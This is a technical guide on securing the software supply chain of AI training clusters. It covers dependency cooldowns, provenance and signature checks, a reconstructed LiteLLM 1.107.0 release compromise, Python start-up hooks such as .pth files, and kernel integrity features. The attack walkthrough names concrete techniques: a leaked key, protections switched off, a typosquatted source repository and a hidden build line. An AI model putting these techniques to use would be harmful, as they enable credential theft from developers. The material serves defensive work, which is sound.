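A cooldown blocks installation of a new package version until it has been public for a set time. In pip 26.1, the option `--uploaded-prior-to=P7D` makes the installer ignore anything uploaded in the past seven days, and the equivalent uv setting is `exclude-newer = "1 week"`. uv checks each file's upload time rather than the version's release date, so an archive added later to an old release also has to wait. uv writes the cutoff into the lockfile and moves it forward only when someone resolves the dependencies again. According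 to PyPA's *Announcement* (2026), pip has also applied its cutoff to installations from `pylock.toml` since version 26.2.

The usual evidence for cooldowns is a count that the software engineer William Woodruff published in November 2025. Of ten well-known supply-chain attacks, eight were discovered in less than a week. InfoQ's *Pip 26.1 Ships Dependency Cooldowns and Experimental Lockfile Support* quotes Woodruff's conclusion that a 14-day wait would have prevented all but one. Even if the ten attacks were a random sample, the true share caught within a week could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and the sample isn't random because it includes only well-known attacks.

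Datadog Security Labs describes two later attacks that fit the pattern. The attack on the JavaScript package Axios came to light after about three hours, and the tampered packages in the s1ngularity attack were available for about four. A 12-hour wait would have blocked both, though Datadog calls that an aggressive lower bound and says the common advice is one week.

insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, disputes Woodruff's inference. The ten attacks came to light in a world where many people installed new releases at once, and nobody knows how long discovery would take if everybody waited. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, makes a moral objection of the same fact: those who wait rely on others to be hacked first.

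Defenders of cooldowns reply that scanners examine new releases immediately, whether or not anyone has installed them. Researchers who regularly scan PyPI reported Telnyx, and their reports led PyPI to quarantine it. In *pip v26.1 adds support for “Relative Dependency Cooldowns”*, Larson writes that PyPI removes the vast majority of malware within hours. But users who had already run the malware were the first to notice the LiteLLM and Xinference attacks, so some attacks would probably last longer if everyone waited. A cooldown would still stop those that scanners recognise. Adoption is already spreading, and Nesbitt records that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default.

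For a training team, the bigger weakness of waiting is that scanners are unlikely to detect some tampering, such as the xz backdoor. InfoQ describes a WordPress backdoor that lay dormant for eight months before activating on 400,000 sites. A week's wait would probably have missed it, and would probably also miss a library that slightly altered how a model learns.

Waiting also delays security fixes. Savio, in *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful*, argues that known vulnerabilities are the more frequent danger and that cooldowns hinder the tools that fix them. Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default, and PyPI recommends pairing a cooldown with a vulnerability scanner. Waiting is less risky on a training cluster that accepts no connections from the internet than on a public website, but a flaw in the code that reads datasets can still be exploited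 through a dataset.

When a fix can't wait for the cooldown to end, the exemption should be as narrow as possible. Semgrep shows how to do this in uv by giving one package a later cutoff date. Versions uploaded after that date remain blocked, whereas turning off the package's cooldown would allow them all. Semgrep lets its developers grant their own exemptions, which suits a company that wants a safe default with little friction. For a training baseline, an exemption determines what code enters the list, so the same two approvers should review it.

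uv applies cooldowns only to packages from a registry, so they don't cover the GPU packages that training teams often install straight from Git. Git dates are a poor substitute for upload times. Nesbitt notes that Dependabot's cooldown for GitHub build steps uses the date of the tagged commit, so a version tagged 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day check. If an internal mirror doesn't report upload times, uv treats every package on it as unavailable. Teams can exempt the whole mirror, but Semgrep warns against this where the mirror also holds public packages. It is simpler to apply the cooldown when someone copies a package into the mirror.

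How long to wait is a matter of judgment. A team that changes its baseline every few weeks loses little by waiting 14 days instead of seven.

### Comparing the new version with the old

Reviewers can't read all the code, but they can look at what changed. uv's `--upgrade-package` option updates one package and keeps the others at their locked versions, so each change is small enough to examine. Reviewers can use recent attacks to decide what to compare.

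| Compare | Warning sign | Case it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new lockfile | A package that nobody asked for, or a changed download address | – |
| Publisher details in `pylock.toml` | Details that disappear or name a different repository | – |
| File lists of the two archives | A new `.pth` file | LiteLLM 1.82.8, Agent Framework |
| Archive and source repository | No matching release, or files found only in the archive | xz, PyTorch Lightning |
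| Archives published for each version | A source archive that is suddenly missing | Agent Framework |
| Code that runs on import | New downloads, background processes or searches for credentials | Telnyx, Xinference |

The publisher details record which automated workflow uploaded a file. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* recommends checking these details in every lockfile update, because an attacker who uploads directly to PyPI with a stolen password cannot easily reproduce them. The check doesn't work for projects that have never published them.

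Many of the largest dependencies in a training job are compiled libraries. A reviewer can compare their file lists, sizes and hashes with the vendor's, but can't read what changed inside them. For these libraries, the team relies mostly on the vendor and on waiting before approving a new version.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, and uv can export a lockfile to CycloneDX. An AI bill of materials adds the datasets, the starting model and the training settings. A bill of materials describes what a product contains, whereas a baseline specifies in advance what may run. It is mainly useful here after a tampered package is reported, when a team with an inventory for each model can search for the package's name instead of inspecting old containers.

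People often write such inventories by hand, so nothing ties them to the actual run. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that generates the inventory automatically. Users submit a dataset, a model and settings, but cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model in a locked-down container and notes the container image, the settings and the resources used. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, puts the hashes in a signed record of the training step, and writes a signed CycloneDX inventory that refers to that record. Anyone with the files can later ask the platform to check them against these hashes.

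In the researchers' tests on a machine with one consumer GPU, generating the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. That adds 3% to the shortest job and 0.2% to the longest. The result doesn't transfer directly to large models, because hashing time grows with file size. The weights of a 550-billion-parameter model occupy about 1.1 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and one process hashing a gigabyte a second would need 18 minutes. Several machines can share that work, so hashing would still take little time compared with weeks of training.

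AIBoMGen is a proof of concept for small TensorFlow jobs, and its guarantee depends on banning users' own code, which makes up much of frontier training. The platform also makes its record after training, so a tampered library in the container would already have run, and the record would list the tampered image as the one used. The current version lacks hashes of the platform's own code, but Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding them. The platform checks its containers for known flaws with Trivy, the scanner whose compromise led to the LiteLLM attack, so the baseline should also include the tools that make an inventory.

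### What baselines usually leave out

Lists that start from a lockfile tend to omit code that arrives by another route.

| Left out | How it gets into a run | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Files beside packages | Python runs `.pth` files and a file called `sitecustomize.py` at start-up, and may load packages from the user's home folder | Hash whole folders, treat unlisted files as changes, switch off the home folder |
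| The project's own folder | uv by default links to the source folder instead of copying it | Install with `--no-editable` |
| Compiled Python files | Python may run a stored compiled copy in place of the source | Delete them, or hash them too |
| GPU kernel caches | Compilers reuse kernels from earlier jobs | Start with an empty cache, or build it with the container and hash it |
| Code fetched with models | `trust_remote_code` imports Python files from the model's repository | Fix the commit and copy the files to the mirror |
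| Drivers, kernel and firmware | They belong to the host machine, not the container | Record the host image, driver hash and firmware versions |
| Launch settings | An environment variable can make Linux load an extra library first | Put the launch command and environment in the baseline |

Tampering in a cache is easy to overlook because the original files remain correct. By default, Python uses the source file's size and modification time, not its contents, to decide whether a compiled copy is current, so it can run an edited copy even though the source and its hash are unchanged. Similarly, when pip builds a package from source, it may store the result for reuse. On later installations it checks the hash of the original source archive, not of the stored result. If many people can write to a shared cache, any of them could therefore bypass an otherwise strict lockfile.

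### Changing the baseline during a run

A training run that lasts for weeks will need code changes, such as a fix for a crashing driver or an urgent security update. The team should write a new baseline (the list of approved code) instead of editing the current one, and note what changed, why, and from which training step it applies. They should keep the old baseline because an investigator may need to know what code was allowed at step 40,000. It is safest to switch when restarting from a checkpoint, because every machine can move to the new baseline together. If machines update one by one, both baselines have to be valid for a while, and a machine that missed the update will still pass the check.

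Either the engineer who wants a change or an AI agent can prepare it, but two other people should approve it. Training jobs should have read-only access to the baseline. For emergencies, the team can keep two approvers on call. They may waive the cooldown for a particular fix, but not the second approval, because an attacker with a stolen account would also claim that their update was urgent.

The store that holds the baseline needs stronger protection than the code it describes, because anyone who alters the baseline can make tampered code pass the check on every machine. If they alter only the code on one machine, the next check can find the mismatch. The store should therefore have different administrators from the cluster, and all changes to it should be logged on a system that neither group can edit.

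Vandendriessche and colleagues recommend keeping signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key. This prevents theft of the key but not misuse, because anyone who can send the device a request gets a valid signature. The device should therefore require both approvers for each signature. Old signatures also remain valid. If the team removes a dangerous package in baseline 14, an attacker could bring it back by reusing the signed baseline 13. To prevent this, machines must have the current baseline number and refuse any lower one.

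## Checking who built the code, and what a valid signature does not show

A matching hash shows that a file is the copy two people approved, but not where that copy came from. Before approving a package, they can check its build provenance, a signed statement of which source, workflow and build system produced the file. This check can expose a package uploaded directly to PyPI with stolen credentials, as in several of the 2026 attacks. It is much weaker against a release like LiteLLM 1.107.0, which the project's own pipeline built and signed in October 2026.

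### How a package gets its signature

Signing used to depend on a secret key that a maintainer kept for years, and anyone who stole the key could sign in the maintainer's name. Projects that build their packages on a hosted service such as GitHub Actions can now use a key that exists for only a few minutes. The service follows a workflow, a file of build instructions in the project's repository. The maintainer tells PyPI once which repository and workflow may publish the package, an arrangement called Trusted Publishing. Each release then goes through these steps:

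1. The build job requests an identity token from GitHub. This is a short-lived signed message that contains the job's repository, workflow, branch and commit.
2. PyPI compares the token with the registered repository and workflow. If they match, it gives the job an upload password that expires after 15 minutes.
3. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key, with an identity token, to Sigstore, a free public signing service. Sigstore returns a certificate that ties the key to the repository and workflow.
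4. The job calculates the package's hash, signs a statement containing it, and discards the secret key. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log, from which nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence.
5. The job uploads the package to PyPI together with the signed statement, known as an attestation.

Trail of Bits, a security company that helped build the system, notes in *Attestations* (2024) that signing requires nothing from maintainers after the initial registration. PyPI (2024) limited this automatic signing to projects that build on GitHub Actions, use Trusted Publishing and upload with the standard publishing tool. Maintainers can also sign by hand, but PyPI rejects attestations from any signer that isn't a Trusted Publisher, according to its *Producing attestations*.

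The statement uses a format from in-toto, an open framework for recording how source code becomes a finished product. PyPI's *High-performance Rust acceleration for LiteLLM*, the project page of a package called fast_litellm, displays one with these fields (hash shortened):

```
publisher        publish.yml on neul-labs/fast-litellm
statement type   in-toto Statement v1
predicate type   PyPI publish attestation v1
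subject name     fast_litellm-0.1.0.tar.gz
subject digest   sha256:f891170d793e...
```

The subject is the exact file the statement covers. The predicate type is the kind of claim the signer makes about it. A publish attestation claims only that this workflow published this file. SLSA provenance, another predicate type that PyPI accepts, also has fields for the build instructions and for the source code and other inputs the build used.

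### Stating the expected signer

Despite its name, fast_litellm is an independent add-on from the organisation neul-labs, not a LiteLLM release. Its attestation is valid, so a program that checked only for validity would accept it. Anyone can open a GitHub account, create a repository and get a genuine Sigstore certificate for it within minutes. A valid signature therefore proves little unless the verifier also compares the signer with one recorded in advance.

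For each package, the team needs a policy that states the expected build service, repository, workflow and branch. The names must match exactly, because a pattern such as "any repository called litellm" would accept a repository that an attacker created under another account. Since version 2, Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing container images, has required users to state the expected identity when they check a signature made with a short-lived key.

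PyPI's own check doesn't replace this policy. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's PyPI account can register a new repository as a Trusted Publisher, and attestations from that repository will then pass PyPI's check. Only a verifier with a separate record of the old repository will detect the change. The policy should also reject a new version without attestations if earlier versions had them.

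A training team should run these checks when it adds a package to its mirror, and record the expected signer with the baseline. The cluster then only needs to compare hashes.

### SLSA levels and adoption

A provenance statement is only as reliable as the system that produced it. SLSA, the supply-chain specification, grades build systems on three levels above zero:

| Build level | Requirement | What can still go wrong |
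|---|---|---|
| 1 | The builder supplies a record of how it made the package | The record may be unsigned, so an attacker can forge it |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | A malicious build step may be able to reach the signing key |
| 3 | The service isolates builds from one another and keeps signing keys out of reach of build steps | The service may faithfully carry out malicious instructions |

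SLSA's source track has four levels, separate from its build levels. In order, they add version control, a protected history, continuously enforced rules, and review of every change by two people. A high build level gives no assurance about the source, and a project with careful code review can still build its packages on a maintainer's laptop.

Adoption started small. Willison, in *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, estimated that roughly 20,000 packages could attest by default in late 2024, when PyPI had more than half a million projects. A package that can attest has no attestation until its next release. Willison also describes a public tracker that queries PyPI's index for each of the 360 most downloaded packages.

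A team can run the same query on every entry in its lockfile, since an average over popular packages is a poor guide to a particular training job. GPU software is likely to have gaps. PyTorch distributes many of its builds from its own server, and NVIDIA's containers include NVIDIA's build of PyTorch, so PyPI's attestations cover neither. For a container, the team has to check the vendor's signature on the image instead.

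### How LiteLLM 1.107.0 got its signature

LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after the March attack. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes a separate repository for releases, Trusted Publishing, Docker image version labels that nobody can move, and image signing with Cosign. An attacker no longer had a stored PyPI password to steal, and so had to get into the release pipeline.

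Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the intrusion to 27 May 2026, when a configuration file added to a public LiteLLM repository exposed the master key to the company's Agent Platform, a system for running AI coding agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. The attacker used it to enter the platform 136 days later, on 10 October.

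LiteLLM had not given the agents on the platform a limited service account, so they proposed code changes with a token from the GitHub organisation owner's account, which carried all of the owner's rights. GitHub usually makes owners confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but this type of token is exempt. The token gave the attacker control of every LiteLLM repository, and the attacker ran build jobs that sent out two engineers' tokens. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker deleted the records of those jobs minutes later.

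The attacker then proposed a change that would make the release repository fetch its code from somewhere else, but could not get the necessary approvals. So they used the owner's token to switch off the repository's protections and pushed the change directly, between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC on 21 October. The pipeline now took its source from `Berri-AI/litellm`, which differs from the official `BerriAI/litellm` by one hyphen.

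LiteLLM had relaxed another safeguard earlier that week. Normally an engineer starts a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the company's office, approves it. To get fixes out faster, LiteLLM had allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the original rule anyway, though they think the attacker preferred to leave fewer traces in the logs.

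The official pipeline built, signed and published the result. It reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC (4:39 a.m. in California) and the container registries at 11:46. All seven installation files stole credentials and opened a back door whenever Python started. At 11:53 the attacker deleted the records of the release jobs. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI quarantined the version at 13:23. LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove the Docker images. The images stayed on GitHub's container registry until 13:51 and on Docker Hub until 14:20, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a Korean summary of the incident (Park, 2026).

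The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use.

Early coverage followed LiteLLM's first incident post in saying that the GitHub tokens likely came from leaked server logs. Jensen and Wang's account replaces that explanation.

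### Which checks would have passed

KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) notes that the signature and origin looked correct because the release came from the real pipeline. A stricter check might have caught the release, depending on what the provenance contained. The table assumes that each PyPI file had both a publish attestation and SLSA provenance.

| Field | Value for 1.107.0 | Result |
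|---|---|---|
| File hash | The hash of the file the pipeline built | Pass |
| Signature and certificate | Genuine | Pass |
| Public log entry | Present | Pass |
| Repository that ran the build | LiteLLM's release repository | Pass |
| Workflow and branch | Probably the usual ones | Probably pass |
| Commit of the release workflow | A new commit from that morning | Fail, if the policy accepts only commits that someone has reviewed |
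| Repository that supplied the source | `Berri-AI/litellm` | Fail, if the provenance includes it and the policy requires the exact official name |
| Record of source review | None from the official repository | Fail, if the policy requires one |

The certificate identifies the repository whose workflow ran, but here that workflow fetched the code from a different repository. Most verifiers would still take the repository in the certificate as the origin of the code. SLSA provenance has a field for such inputs, but the specification does not require a complete list, even at build level 3. If a build script downloads source with an ordinary command, the provenance may not record the download.

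in-toto offers a stricter arrangement. A project defines each step of its release, who may carry it out, and which files pass from one step to the next. Every step produces a signed record of the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The verifier then checks that the files entering the build are the same ones that left the official source repository. Code from `Berri-AI/litellm` would have failed that comparison, provided that the verifier's copy of the rules was out of the attacker's reach. Someone with an owner's token could have changed a copy in LiteLLM's repositories.

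The public log could have helped LiteLLM itself. Deleting job records on GitHub does not remove an entry from Sigstore's log, and a program watching the log could have alerted the company as soon as its pipeline signed an unplanned release. If the alert had woken someone, the staff would have found out over an hour earlier than they did.

The container images raise a further problem because, at the time, LiteLLM signed them with a stored key instead of short-lived ones. LiteLLM replaced that key on 23 October and switched to short-lived keys on 15 November. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* still tells users to check releases from before 21 October against the previous key. Users therefore can't simply reject everything that key signed, and a copy of the malicious image in an internal mirror could still pass a signature check today. The team has to block that image by its digest. Short-lived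 keys leave no stored key to steal, but an attacker who hijacks the pipeline can still use them to produce valid signatures.

### Rebuilding the package

When a build is reproducible, meaning it always produces the same bytes, outsiders can rebuild the package and compare hashes without trusting the original build system. If several organisations do this, an attacker has to compromise all of them, or something they share, such as the compiler.

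Rebuilders must choose the source themselves. Rebuilding LiteLLM 1.107.0 from the official source tag would have produced a package without the malware, with hashes that differed from the malicious package's. But someone who followed a provenance statement to `Berri-AI/litellm` could have reproduced the malicious package exactly. Likewise, a rebuild from the xz project's release archives would have reproduced the xz backdoor.

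Many builds are not reproducible, for trivial reasons. A compiler may insert the current time or the path of the build folder into its output, and an archive may store its files in whatever order the disk returned them. Developers can remove most of these differences by fixing the timestamp, folder, file order and tool versions. Until they do, a different hash doesn't show tampering, so someone has to examine what differs.

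### Comparing the package with its source

Comparing files is easier because it requires no rebuild. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, already keeps a hash of every file, so a program can hash each file in a package and look for a matching hash in the repository.

SafeDep, a security company, did this for the tampered release. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the source archive on PyPI matched a commit on the project's main branch except for five edited files. The only suspicious edit was one added line in the build settings:

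```
data = "cook"
```

This line told the build tool to copy a folder called `cook`, which held the malware, into the finished package. The attacker had left the folder out of the source archive, so a reviewer who read only that archive would have seen the line but none of the malicious code. The three malicious files were visible in the ready-to-install packages but had no counterparts in the public repository. A rule that every Python file in a package must also exist in the repository would have flagged all seven.

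The comparison also shows that a strict check of this kind would have raised false alarms on legitimate LiteLLM releases. The other four edited files had each gained a harmless line that legitimate releases also contain. The tag for version 1.107.0 pointed to an earlier commit, whose settings file gave the version as 1.108.0. A team can list the expected differences for each package, but it should approve exact edits, because an exception for the whole settings file would have let the `cook` line through.

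The simpler check for a GitHub release with the same version number would have missed this package because the official repository had a clean tag for 1.107.0.

Even a full comparison finds only code that is missing from the public source. The attacker could have used the owner's token to put the malware into the official repository, and the package would have matched. But anyone who looked at the project's recent changes could then have seen the code.

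### PyTorch and other large compiled packages

Both methods work best for packages written mostly in Python. PyTorch also includes a lot of C++ and CUDA code, which users receive as compiled libraries of hundreds of megabytes.

| Part of a GPU package | Compare with source | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Python files | Yes, apart from generated files | Yes |
| Compiled open-source code | No | Yes, but the bytes match only with the same compilers, settings and build paths |
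| Closed libraries such as cuDNN | No | No, since outsiders do not have the source |

A file comparison would catch an added Python file in PyTorch but not a changed function in a compiled library. To detect that change, someone has to compile PyTorch with the same versions of the C++ compiler and CUDA toolkit, for the same GPU models, and compare the hashes of the two libraries. This takes hours on an ordinary machine and gives a clear answer only if they control every source of variation. If the hashes differ, tools can compare the two libraries' function lists and machine code, but thousands of harmless differences could easily hide one malicious change.

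A well-resourced training team can compile PyTorch from an approved commit and put its own build in the baseline, which avoids the comparison with PyPI. Two people can check the build by running it on separate machines from the same container and comparing the results. This is easier than matching an outside build because the team controls every setting. With its own build, the team doesn't have to trust PyTorch's release pipeline, but it must still trust the compiler, the closed NVIDIA libraries and the source code.

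### Signing models and datasets

The same tools can sign the other files that go into a training run. A large model may consist of hundreds of files, so the publisher hashes each one, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, maintains a model-signing project that works this way and supports Sigstore. A team that fine-tunes someone else's model can then check that its copy is complete and unchanged, including any Python files that the loading library would run. A dataset publisher can sign a list of data files in the same way, so that users can detect whether a storage provider has replaced one.

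When checking a model's signature, the team also has to state the expected signer, since anyone can sign a copy of a well-known model under their own name. A valid signature does not show how the publisher made the files, so a model can have one even if a tampered library altered it during training.

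## Checking everything before the first line of dependency code runs

The start gate compares the machines that are about to train with the approved baseline. A job may not run any dependency code, receive any passwords or use the network until it passes this check. A machine that joins the job later has to pass the same check.

The gate must run outside the training environment, because a malicious `.pth` file would run before any Python check inside it. The launcher torchrun is a Python program, so such a file runs at least twice before the first line of the training script.

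### Holding the job and checking in order

The scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, holds each new job and sends its details to a checker, a separate service that the cluster's administrators cannot change. A small helper program on each training machine's host system reads files for the checker without running anything from the container.

```
hold job
b = newest baseline
require two approvers' signatures on b
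require b.number == current baseline number
require job's launch command and environment == b.launch

for each machine, in parallel:
    require firmware, kernel and driver match b.host
    require image digest == b.image
    mount image read-only, attach empty caches
    require list of all file hashes == b.files   # none missing, none extra

when every machine has passed:
    open the network to storage and the job's other machines
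    send short-lived secrets
    start Python
```

If a `require` line is false, or the answer doesn't arrive in time, the job stays on hold and the checker alerts someone. The first three checks don't need a training machine, so the checker can run them while the job is queued.

The checker verifies the host before the container because the helper relies on the host's kernel to read files. A tampered kernel could give the helper a clean file and Python a different one. The checker therefore starts with a hardware-signed report of what each machine loaded at boot.

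The file hashes are needed in addition to the image digest. Container software checks the digest when it downloads an image, then unpacks the layers into ordinary folders. If someone later edits a file in those folders, the image still has the right digest. The helper hashes the unpacked files after the read-only mount, because if it hashed them first, someone could change a file before the mount.

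Every machine has to pass the checks before any of them gets secrets or a connection to the others. PyTorch has no built-in access control for traffic between machines, so one tampered machine could attack the rest. The machines get the secrets last because malware can copy them in a few seconds. The password for downloading the image stays with the host, where code in the container can't read it. Even after the checks pass, the job should be able to reach only the addresses it needs, in case approved code turns out to be malicious.

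Failing closed also means a broken checker can stop all training, so a team should run several checkers. If the baseline store is unreachable, a checker can verify the signatures on a saved copy of the baseline but can't confirm that the copy is the newest, so the job has to wait.

Ordinary drift will probably cause more delays than outages will. If each of 96 machines has a 0.5% chance of an innocent mismatch, at least one will fail the check in 38% of starts. The team can swap a failing machine for a spare, but it should save the machine's files and hash list before reinstalling anything, because the mismatch may come from an attack. When several machines fail in the same way, swapping them would only hide the cause.

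### How long the checks take

Suppose the container image holds 20 GB and each machine hashes 1 GB a second. The hashing takes 20 seconds whether the job has one machine or 96, because the machines work in parallel. One checker that read the 96 copies in turn would need 32 minutes. For a job with 768 GPUs, 20 idle seconds waste 4.3 GPU-hours. A job that restarted ten times a day would lose 0.2% of its time this way.

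A single process may hash files more slowly than assumed. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. If it takes five, the speed is a third of a gigabyte per second, and the 20 GB image would take a minute. Splitting the image's files among several processes makes up most of the difference.

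Storage can be a tighter limit. If all 96 machines read their copy from a shared store that delivers 20 GB a second in total, the check takes 96 seconds. With copies on local disks, the machines don't have to share that bandwidth.

### What Python runs before the script

Before Python runs a training script, it loads a module called `site`, which prepares the folders where installed packages live. According to the Python documentation's *site* page, Python first goes through the `.pth` files in each folder alphabetically, adding the paths they list and running their `import` lines. It then looks for a module called `sitecustomize` and runs it, followed by `usercustomize` if the user's own package folder is active.

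Two options change this, and their names can be confusing. Only `-S` stops Python from loading `site`. The `-I` option, which the Python documentation's *Command line and environment* page describes as isolated mode, makes Python ignore its own environment variables, the user's package folder and the script's folder. But Python still loads `site` in this mode, as Heimes (2015), a Python core developer, confirmed in a bug report, so a `.pth` file in the main package folder runs as usual.

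| At start-up | No option | `-I` | `-S` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.pth` code in the main package folder | Runs | Runs | Does not run |
| `sitecustomize` | Runs | Runs | Does not run |
| `.pth` code in the user's package folder, `usercustomize` | Runs | Does not run | Does not run |
| Folders named in the `PYTHONPATH` variable | Searched | Ignored | Searched |
| The script's own folder | Searched | Ignored | Searched |

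A team can use both options together, but with `-S` Python no longer finds installed packages such as PyTorch, so the launch script has to add the package folder to the search path itself. Python ignores the `.pth` files in that folder if the script edits the path directly, but processes them if the script calls `site.addsitedir`. Every other Python process the job starts, including the one for each GPU, needs the same options.

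Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, began to phase out code in `.pth` files. Packages can now ship a `.start` file, which names a function for Python to call at start-up. If a `.pth` file has a `.start` file of the same name in the same directory, Python ignores the `import` lines in the `.pth` file. Otherwise, version 3.15 still executes those lines, and shows a deprecation notice only if the user has turned on detailed messages. Python will stop executing them in version 3.18, due in 2029 if the yearly schedule holds.

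*PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026), which proposed the change, cites the recent supply-chain attacks as a reason for it. A function in a named module is easier to review than a line of code hidden in a list of folders. The proposal also acknowledges that a malicious package can still run code through the new files, so reviewers who look for new `.pth` files in an update should look for `.start` files too. The change won't affect many training jobs for some time, since the 2026 NVIDIA container described earlier has Python 3.12.

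Even with both options, some code runs before a Python checker can act. Someone could have altered the interpreter or its standard library, and Linux loads any library named in the `LD_PRELOAD` variable before Python itself. `-I` does not prevent this, because it ignores only Python's own environment variables. The options are a useful extra restriction on the job, but the comparison with the baseline should still run outside it.

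### The gap between checking a file and using it

A start gate checks a file before Python reads it, so it misses any change made in between. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In a training job, the gap can last for days, because programs often import a module only when they first need it. Python 3.15 makes late loading more common with lazy imports, which postpone loading a module until the program first uses it, according to *What's new in Python 3.15* in the Python documentation.

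A read-only mount keeps the job from changing its own files, but an administrator of the host, or malware with the same rights, can still write to the disk underneath. The Linux kernel can detect such changes by checking data against a hash tree each time it reads the data from the disk.

For a 20 GB image, the tree starts from about 4.9 million blocks of 4,096 bytes. The build system hashes each block. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit into one new block, and hashing those blocks gives the next level:

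```
data blocks          4,882,813
hashes, level 1         38,147 blocks
hashes, level 2            299 blocks
hashes, level 3              3 blocks
hashes, level 4              1 block
root hash                   32 bytes
```

To check a data block, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the entry one level up, then hashes the block containing that entry, and so on up to the root. This takes at most five hashes, and fewer once the upper levels are in memory. The tree adds 157 MB, or 0.8%, to the image. The baseline needs only the root hash, since a change to any block would produce a different root.

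The Linux kernel feature dm-verity does this for a whole disk volume. The kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page describes it as transparent and read-only, so programs read the volume like any other. If a block doesn't match its expected hash, the read fails by default. A job could therefore crash on day ten, when it first imports an altered module. The gate can catch the problem before the job starts by reading the whole volume once, which takes about as long as the 20-second hash. The kernel then checks later reads.

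A related feature, fs-verity, builds a hash tree for each file. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page explains that once the feature is enabled on a file, the kernel makes that file read-only and verifies every read. This suits a host where only some files must stay unchanged. But fs-verity protects file contents, not the list of files in a folder, so an attacker could still add a `.pth` file next to the protected ones. dm-verity also covers folder listings, so it is the better choice for a finished container image.

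Model weights have a similar gap between being checked and being used. The processor checks the file and then copies it to the GPU, and someone who controls the host could change the data during the copy. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing the weights on the GPU itself. They have built the GPU hashing, but protecting the check in hardware depends on what they list as future Intel features.

### Refusing unapproved code when it loads

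Hash trees protect the image, but a program can also load code from elsewhere, such as a scratch folder. To stop that, the machine has to allow or block code each time it loads.

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can block altered files before they run when it is in enforcing mode. Each approved file carries a signed hash in its metadata. When a program starts or loads a library, the kernel hashes the file and refuses to load it if the result doesn't match the signed hash. IMA can also record hashes without blocking files, which is a form of monitoring. A newer kernel feature, Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), skips the per-file hashes and lets programs and libraries run only from approved places, such as a dm-verity volume.

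Neither works well for Python by default. *Adding support for Linux IMA*, a thread on Python's developer forum, explains that IMA checks a script started directly, as `./train.py`, but not one started with `python train.py`, because the kernel treats this as an approved program, Python, opening a text file. Imported modules and code typed on the command line also go unchecked. An administrator can set IMA to check every file owned by root, however a program uses it. This covers the modules in a typical image but not files that the job's own account creates.

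Linux 6.14 added a flag, `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`, that lets an interpreter check whether the kernel would allow a script to execute before running it. Two further settings tell interpreters to run only files that pass this check and to refuse typed-in commands. *Executability check* (2024), a page in the Linux kernel documentation, recommends that interpreters pass the kernel the file they have already opened, not its name, since the name could point to a different file a moment later.

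Even then a small gap remains, because someone may be able to write to the script after the check. Patchew's *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, a kernel proposal from August 2025, suggested a new flag to block such writes. A dm-verity volume doesn't have this problem because it is read-only.

The standard version of Python doesn't use the kernel's flag. When a participant in the forum thread offered to add support, someone replied that the Python project doesn't have the staff to promise that such a check is complete, and recommended that organisations build their own version of Python with the existing hooks.

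The relevant hook dates from Python 3.8. Dower (2018), in *PEP 578*, introduced a function called `open_code`, which Python uses whenever it opens a file in order to run it. By default it just opens the file. A custom build can replace it with a function like this:

```
open_code(path):
    data = read the whole file at path
    if hash(data) != approved hash for path:
        log it and stop the process
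    return data
```

Python then runs the bytes that the function returns and doesn't read the file again, so changing the file after the check doesn't affect what runs. Only compiled C code can install the hook, and it can do so before Python starts up. Python also opens `.pth` files through the hook, so such a hook would have stopped the LiteLLM and Agent Framework triggers. Nobody can replace the hook once it is installed, but malicious code already running in the same process might tamper with it in memory.

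OSV's *PSF-2026-9* (2026), a March advisory, reports that Python failed to use the `open_code` hook for compiled files that come without their source. The affected versions include releases up to 3.14.3. Compiled extensions are a more lasting problem. Heimes (2019), in *PEP 578*, a mailing-list exchange with Dower, notes that Linux loads a shared library by file name, so even if Python checks the file first, the system opens it a second time. IMA and IPE handle this case well, so a team that wants to cover both Python code and compiled extensions has to combine the hook with one of them.

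| Code arrives as | dm-verity | IMA, enforcing | `open_code` hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program or compiled library in the image | Checked | Checked | Not checked |
| A Python module or `.pth` file in the image | Checked | Only if the policy covers all root-owned files | Checked |
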